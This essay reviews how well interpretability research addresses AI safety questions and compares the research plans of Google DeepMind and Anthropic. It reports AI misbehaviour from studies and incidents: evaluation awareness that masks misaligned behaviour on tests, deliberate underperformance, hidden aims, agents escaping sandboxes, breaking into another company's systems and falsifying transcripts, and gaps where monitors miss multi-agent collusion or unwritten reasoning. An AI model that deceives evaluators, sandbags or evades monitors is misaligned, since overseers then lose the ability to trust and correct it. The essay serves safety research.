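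Gao points to progress in weight-sparse networks, where about half a dozen neurons and attention channels can explain behaviour roughly as complex as the Mary and John task. The GPT-2 small circuit for that task needs more than two dozen whole attention heads. The sparse circuits also pass a somewhat stricter ablation test. But every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests that Gao's team can devise. Gao takes this to mean that the field has room to improve and a way to measure improvement. It also means that nobody understands a network well enough to support a safety case's claim that a danger is absent.

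The sparse circuits are also too favourable a guide to whether interpretability can rule out a danger. Gao acknowledges that neurons and connections picked at random from the whole network are generally much harder to interpret than those in the circuits researchers have isolated. An auditor looking for a hidden mechanism has to understand the parts outside those circuits too.

People may be unable to understand a model completely. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that a terabyte-sized model may have no explanation short enough for anyone to grasp. A commenter on Nanda's post suggested a way around this. If researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and discard the rest, along with anything hidden in it. Someone replied that this part could still carry hidden information, in the exact values of its activations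 or in features that don't quite mean what their labels say. Another commenter estimated that existing explanations account for at most 20 to 50 per cent of even the small pieces of models they cover.

ARC hopes to find and use explanations automatically, so its plan doesn't require people to read them. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the organisation's executive director describes two bets. The first is that every regularity in a network's behaviour has an explanation, which the director thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network was, which the director thinks is less than 50 per cent likely. Overall, the director gives ARC a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, the director thinks there is a significant chance of finding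 out within 6 to 12 months.

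## Safety questions and kinds of system with little evidence

*Reverse engineering*, a page in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that only 100 to 200 people work full-time on mechanistic interpretability. The choices of a few teams therefore have a large effect on which safety questions get studied.

### Four tests of coverage

Nobody appears to have published a count of interpretability papers by safety use. A count would be a poor guide to the evidence anyway, because twenty papers on instructed lies could reveal less about spontaneous deception than one good study of a real case. The ratings in the table are judgements based on whether a question has several studies, whether those studies used realistic cases and compared interpretability with simpler methods, and whether other teams have repeated the results.

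| Safety question | Several studies | Realistic cases | Compared with simpler methods | Repeated by other teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a user seeking help with misuse? | Yes | Yes, including live traffic | Yes; probes mainly save compute | Similar results at three companies |
| Is the model lying? | Yes | Mostly instructed or trained lies | Yes; uneven gains | Yes, and some results got weaker |
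| Does it have a hidden aim? | Yes | No, planted aims | Yes; clearest gain without training data | In part |
| Does it recognise a test? | Yes, mostly by Anthropic | Yes, audits of commercial models | Rarely | In part |
| Is it underperforming on purpose? | Few | Mostly planted passwords | Yes; extra training worked better | No |
| Does it still have dangerous knowledge? | Yes | Exam questions on public models | Rarely | In part |
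| What does it value? | Few, mostly on traits | Rarely | Rarely | For traits only |
| How will it behave in new situations? | Few | In part | Yes; no gain found | No |
| Does its written reasoning match its computation? | Few, mostly single cases | In part | Rarely | No |

Some of the most practical results concern evaluation awareness. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) reports that, in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to zero. The rate rose to about 8 per cent when Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness. The vector came from a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better. Hua and colleagues have also used steering to counter evaluation awareness in an open model trained to have it.

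There is one case of deliberate underperformance more natural than a planted password. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examined why Claude 3.5 Haiku gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the prompt hints at a harmful purpose. On 129 questions, such hints cut its accuracy from 100 to 48.1 per cent. But the model was reacting to a user who seemed dangerous, not hiding an ability from its evaluators, and Anthropic presented the work as preliminary.

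In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied public models that other researchers had trained to forget facts useful for cyberattacks, comparing each neuron with its counterpart in the original model. Most of the forgetting methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and some seemed to work through mechanisms that resemble backdoors. Deeb and Roger had reached a similar conclusion with a different approach, retraining models on some of the facts they had been trained to forget. An auditor can use retraining alone to check whether the knowledge survives, but comparing neurons adds an explanation of how a method hid it.

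### Goals and values

A trait such as flattery describes how a model tends to answer, while a goal is an outcome that the model pursues in different ways as circumstances change. A model that recommends a certain cloud provider whenever a customer asks may only have a habit. If it also omits a rival's price cut from a report and chooses software that works only with the provider it recommends, a goal becomes a better explanation.

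The auditing game with the model that pleased reward models is the closest thing to a study of goals. The later version in Llama kept acting on biases it had not been trained to act on, even after it was trained not to confess, which is some evidence that its aim was stable. But the model learned that aim from documents that described it. A model that formed an aim during ordinary training might contain no such description for a tool to find.

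It is also unclear what researchers should look for. In a companion post on research directions, Google DeepMind's interpretability team points out that researchers often use human notions such as goals, intentions and beliefs in safety arguments and hope they apply to models. If a model's choices come from many separate habits, no tool will find a single representation of its values. Persona vectors don't settle whether these notions apply, because a model can have a measurable tendency towards flattery without wanting anything.

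### Plans carried over long agent runs

Most interpretability methods explain a single forward pass, the run of the network that produces one token. An agent working on a long task produces many thousands of tokens, each chosen partly at random. Google DeepMind's team calls the interpretability of models that reason at length "extremely neglected".

Random sampling of tokens makes patching difficult. Attribution patching relies on gradients, but a choice between discrete tokens has no gradient. Activation patching compares two runs at matching tokens, but a patch that changes one early token may change the text that follows, so later tokens no longer match. Researchers can edit the written reasoning instead, but the model then has to continue from text it might never have written.

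Projects that the DeepMind team supervised avoid some of these problems by treating sentences as the units of analysis. To measure a sentence's effect, researchers cut the reasoning off just before it, let the model finish 100 times, and count the right answers. They then do the same from just after the sentence. If 40 of the 100 continuations are right without the sentence and 75 are right with it, the sentence raised the chance of a right answer by about 35 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13 points. Scoring every sentence in a 200-sentence piece of reasoning would take 20,100 continuations.

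This method identifies steps worth examining with white-box tools, but it uses only text. It can also miss a plan that the model would restate if one sentence were removed. For an agent, each continuation would need its own copy of the files and systems the agent was using.

The strongest evidence from activations in long runs comes from Anthropic's investigation of its cybersecurity incidents and FAR.AI's probes for sabotage by coding agents. Both score individual tokens or steps, so neither follows a plan from when the model forms it to a much later action that depends on it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) included an early report on turn-averaged SAEs, which analyze whole conversation turns instead of single tokens. This could make long transcripts easier to search, but a feature that recurs in every turn may reflect the subject of the task rather than a plan.

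One of the most serious agent incidents so far seems to have produced no evidence from activations. In July 2026, agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched METR's 91-page report and found no mention of activations or interpretability. OpenAI's 51-page report mentioned neither. The investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, and METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of those it evaluated, all on a small scale.

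Investigators can normally recreate activations by running the same model on the transcript, so they don't need stored copies. But this requires an accurate transcript and access to the model. METR couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either. Storing the activations from every layer in advance would be expensive. For a model with 80 layers and 8,000 numbers in its residual stream, at two bytes per number, a million tokens would take up 1.28 terabytes. Saving a single layer would take only 16 gigabytes, but someone would have to choose the layer before knowing what had gone wrong.

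### Groups of interacting models

The main monitoring and auditing experiments examine one model at a time, even though companies increasingly run agents in teams. A group of models can behave badly even if each one behaves well. Suppose one agent is trying to break into a system and asks a second agent to write a login script, without saying what the script is for. The second agent's activations should look much like those for ordinary programming. An investigator would have to examine the first agent, or connect the two agents' actions.

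No study of the internals of a group of AI agents stands out as the best. Activation oracles and NLAs are each trained for one target model, and a probe's direction has no fixed meaning in another model, so a team built from three different models would need three sets of tools. The messages between agents are easier to compare because they are text. Researchers should therefore test whether activations add anything to a monitor that reads every message. Such a monitor would be a stronger baseline than one that sees only one agent's output.

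### Reasoning that isn't written out

Unwritten reasoning has become a more urgent problem as models have improved. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

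The most direct tool for recovering unwritten steps is the Jacobian lens, which revealed "spider" when Claude was working out how many legs a web-spinning animal has. The lens is an average over many tokens, and a few very noisy ones can spoil it. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version called the J++ lens that reduces this problem. It sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate matrix for each, and combines them:

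J = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + w₃J₃ + …

Training sets the cluster weights w, mostly by discarding clusters that give poor results. Suppose that, for one entry of the matrix, 90 tokens each give a value of 1 and 10 noisy tokens each give −19. The ordinary average is (90 − 190)/100 = −1, which has the wrong sign for most tokens. If the noisy tokens form their own cluster and that cluster gets a weight of zero, the result is 1.

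With this and some smaller changes, the J++ lens found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original did. But researchers can score such a test only if they already know those steps. Nobody knows them for a hard mathematics problem that a model solves silently, let alone for a plan the model has reason to hide. Researchers also haven't compared the lens with text monitors on real misbehaviour at a fixed false-alarm rate, and a developer would need that comparison before using the lens as an alarm.

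Future models may write down even less of their reasoning. In latent reasoning models, the intermediate steps are vectors that the model feeds back to itself, instead of words. Google DeepMind's team thinks that AI developers will probably move to such models eventually, because a vector can hold far more information than a token. There would then be no written reasoning to monitor. The team wants researchers to develop a replacement, such as a way to translate the vectors into language, but doesn't know which of today's experimental models resemble the ones that companies will use.

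A model's written reasoning may also not match the computation that produced its answer. The evidence for this is mainly individual cases, such as the attribution graph in which Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from the user's suggested answer. These cases show that the mismatch happens, but not how often it happens in current models or on which tasks.

### Predicting the effect of a training change

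A developer would like to know before training whether a new dataset will make a model deceptive. *Alignment Forecasting* reports the best forecasts so far, which came from reading the data without using activations.

Internal evidence may help predict the effects of fine-tuning. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had after pretraining, in models with backdoors, emergent misalignment or traits picked up from seemingly unrelated data. If this is generally true, researchers could list the functions that a dataset is likely to strengthen and test each one in the original model. But Shone and Dunlap compared models after fine-tuning, so they knew which changes to explain, while a forecaster would have to choose among all the functions the data might strengthen.

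Researchers can also try to control what a model learns, which doesn't require an accurate forecast. In a method called CAFT, they remove the directions for an unwanted concept from the activations during fine-tuning, so the model has to find a solution without it. Google DeepMind's team suggests testing such methods by training a model on bad data and trying to make it learn the narrow bad behaviour without becoming misaligned in general, while keeping the data and the loss the same. This would be a demanding test of whether researchers understand generalisation. The team warns that enough training pressure will defeat any such intervention, and that companies can often use better data instead.

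### Beyond the standard transformer

Nearly all the evidence about safety comes from transformers, and Barez and colleagues list transferring methods to other architectures among the field's open problems. Many of the transformer experiments used dense models, in which every MLP runs on every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some experts run on each token, and part of a patch's effect may come from changing which ones run.

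For example, suppose a router runs expert A if the first entry of an activation is larger and expert B if the second is larger. A adds half the second entry to the score for an answer, and B adds twice the second entry. With an activation of (2, 1), A runs and adds 0.5. If researchers patch the activation to (2, 3), B runs and adds 6, so the score rises by 5.5. If they force A to keep running, it adds 1.5, so the score rises by 1. The other 4.5 comes from switching experts. Researchers should report both results, because the first patch changes which expert runs as well as the activation it receives.

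Goodfire's work on the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is the most detailed study of this kind of model, but it doesn't cover a complete safety task. testingthewaters expects at least some of this work to apply to companies' secret architectures, perhaps until fully recurrent networks become the norm.

Recurrent networks pass information from token to token through a memory of fixed size. State-space models are a modern version of this idea. In their simplest form, the state after token t is

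s(t) = A s(t−1) + B x(t),

where x is the input, and A and B are learned. If A is ½ and B is 1, the inputs 2 and 1 produce a final state of 2, and so do the inputs 0 and 2. Patching the state therefore replaces information from all earlier tokens at once, whereas in a transformer researchers can often patch the stream of the one token that mattered. Probes are easier to transfer because they can read a state just as they read any other vector.

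Barez and colleagues mention older work on recurrent networks. Studies from the 1990s extracted simple rule-following machines from them, and studies from 2015 and 2016 found neurons that track quotation marks and brackets. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the discovery of induction heads with helping to improve state-space models. This is a good example of interpretability contributing to the design of a new architecture, but it doesn't test whether that architecture is safe.

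A diffusion model turns random noise into an image or text over many steps, running a network at each one. The same feature might have different effects at early and late steps, and a patch at one step changes the input to all the later ones. A researcher who has found a feature for violence at one step would therefore have to check it at others before relying on it.

Interpretability research on images lacks safety tests more than it lacks methods. Much of the field began with image classifiers, but recognising cats and cars is very different from detecting a dangerous request in a photograph of handwritten instructions. The main published tests of misuse probes used text, so they don't show how often the probes would miss the same request in an image.

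There is little evidence on languages other than English, and it is not encouraging. The SAE feature for living rooms failed on French translations, which shows that testing only in English can miss a large gap. Steering methods also made answers less relevant when users wrote in other languages. Developers could check for such gaps with fairly little effort by translating a labelled test set and measuring the miss rate in each language at the same threshold. Native speakers would have to check the translations of slang and threats, which automatic translation may soften.

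### Why the gaps persist

Misuse is the best-covered safety question and the easiest to label, whereas nobody can label a model's values just by reading a transcript. Researchers can deliberately give a model a particular value, but they tend to choose values that are easy to describe and score, so these test cases are probably simpler than the values they are meant to represent.

Easy tests can also misdirect research. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 improving SAE reconstruction, but it couldn't say what a lower reconstruction error would let anyone do, and it learned more from practical tasks.

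Cost gives researchers a reason to study short prompts and small models. A university group can study one sentence in a small model many times for the price of examining one long run of a large agent. However, several of the neglected questions arise only in long runs of large agents.

Many researchers also lack access to the models in which the behaviour occurs. An outside researcher can send prompts to a commercial model, but the company's interface doesn't return activations or allow patching. Published weights give full access and let other teams check a result without asking permission. But the strongest models are closed, and open ones may not yet show the behaviour. Researchers can train an open model to show it, as Hua and colleagues did for evaluation awareness, but then they are studying a planted problem again.

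Unpublished weights limit replication more than discovery, because only the company's own researchers can study them. Companies have good reasons not to publish weights, including the risks of theft and misuse. But an internal finding about a closed model is best treated as a single team's result, however careful the work.

### The plans of Google DeepMind and Anthropic

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced its turn to practical problems and recommended trying simple methods first, such as prompting and probes. The team limits the time for exploratory work, ideally to two weeks, after which researchers look for a task that can test what they have found. The team doesn't mind if the result no longer counts as mechanistic interpretability.

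A year later, Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now focuses on monitoring misalignment that models don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also still does basic research on how models think and generalise. Its reasons are more specific than DeepMind's, because by then models had attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

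Both plans address unwritten reasoning, the gap most likely to get better evidence soon. They should also produce more explanations of individual incidents. Google DeepMind's team wants to find out whether a model that did something harmful was scheming or confused, and Anthropic's investigations have the same purpose. Such case studies could reveal a lot about what a model was doing during a long run, but even many of them would not provide an account of what the model values.

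The plans differ more on prediction. Anthropic wants to anticipate how training will shape future models, and its basic research on generalisation tries to fill that gap more directly. DeepMind's team would compare models before and after a safety technique and run tests such as the one for narrow misalignment. Neither company makes groups of interacting models or other languages a main priority, and neither plan gives outsiders access to closed weights.

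OpenAI's direction is less clear. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. A deal could let researchers test the claim about legible neurons on some of the strongest closed models, but it could also leave the field with one fewer independent group.

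*The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticizes the practical turn, arguing that interpretability researchers have to do the extra work of studying internals and still beat black-box methods that skip it. On this view, the work that survives is whatever scores well, even if it explains little. Research with no obvious use can also turn out to matter later, and nobody can plan for that with a two-week limit.

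The objection is partly justified for goals and generalisation, where researchers don't yet know what a good test would look like. The Jacobian lens, now one of the main tools for studying reasoning that models don't write out, came from research on how models organise their thinking. But without practical tests, researchers can spend years on a measure such as SAE reconstruction without learning whether improving it makes the tools more useful, and a developer choosing a safeguard has to know whether a simpler method works as well. Anthropic's mix of incident investigations and basic research seems better suited to the least studied questions, provided that Anthropic compares the resulting tools with simple baselines as strictly as DeepMind's team recommends.
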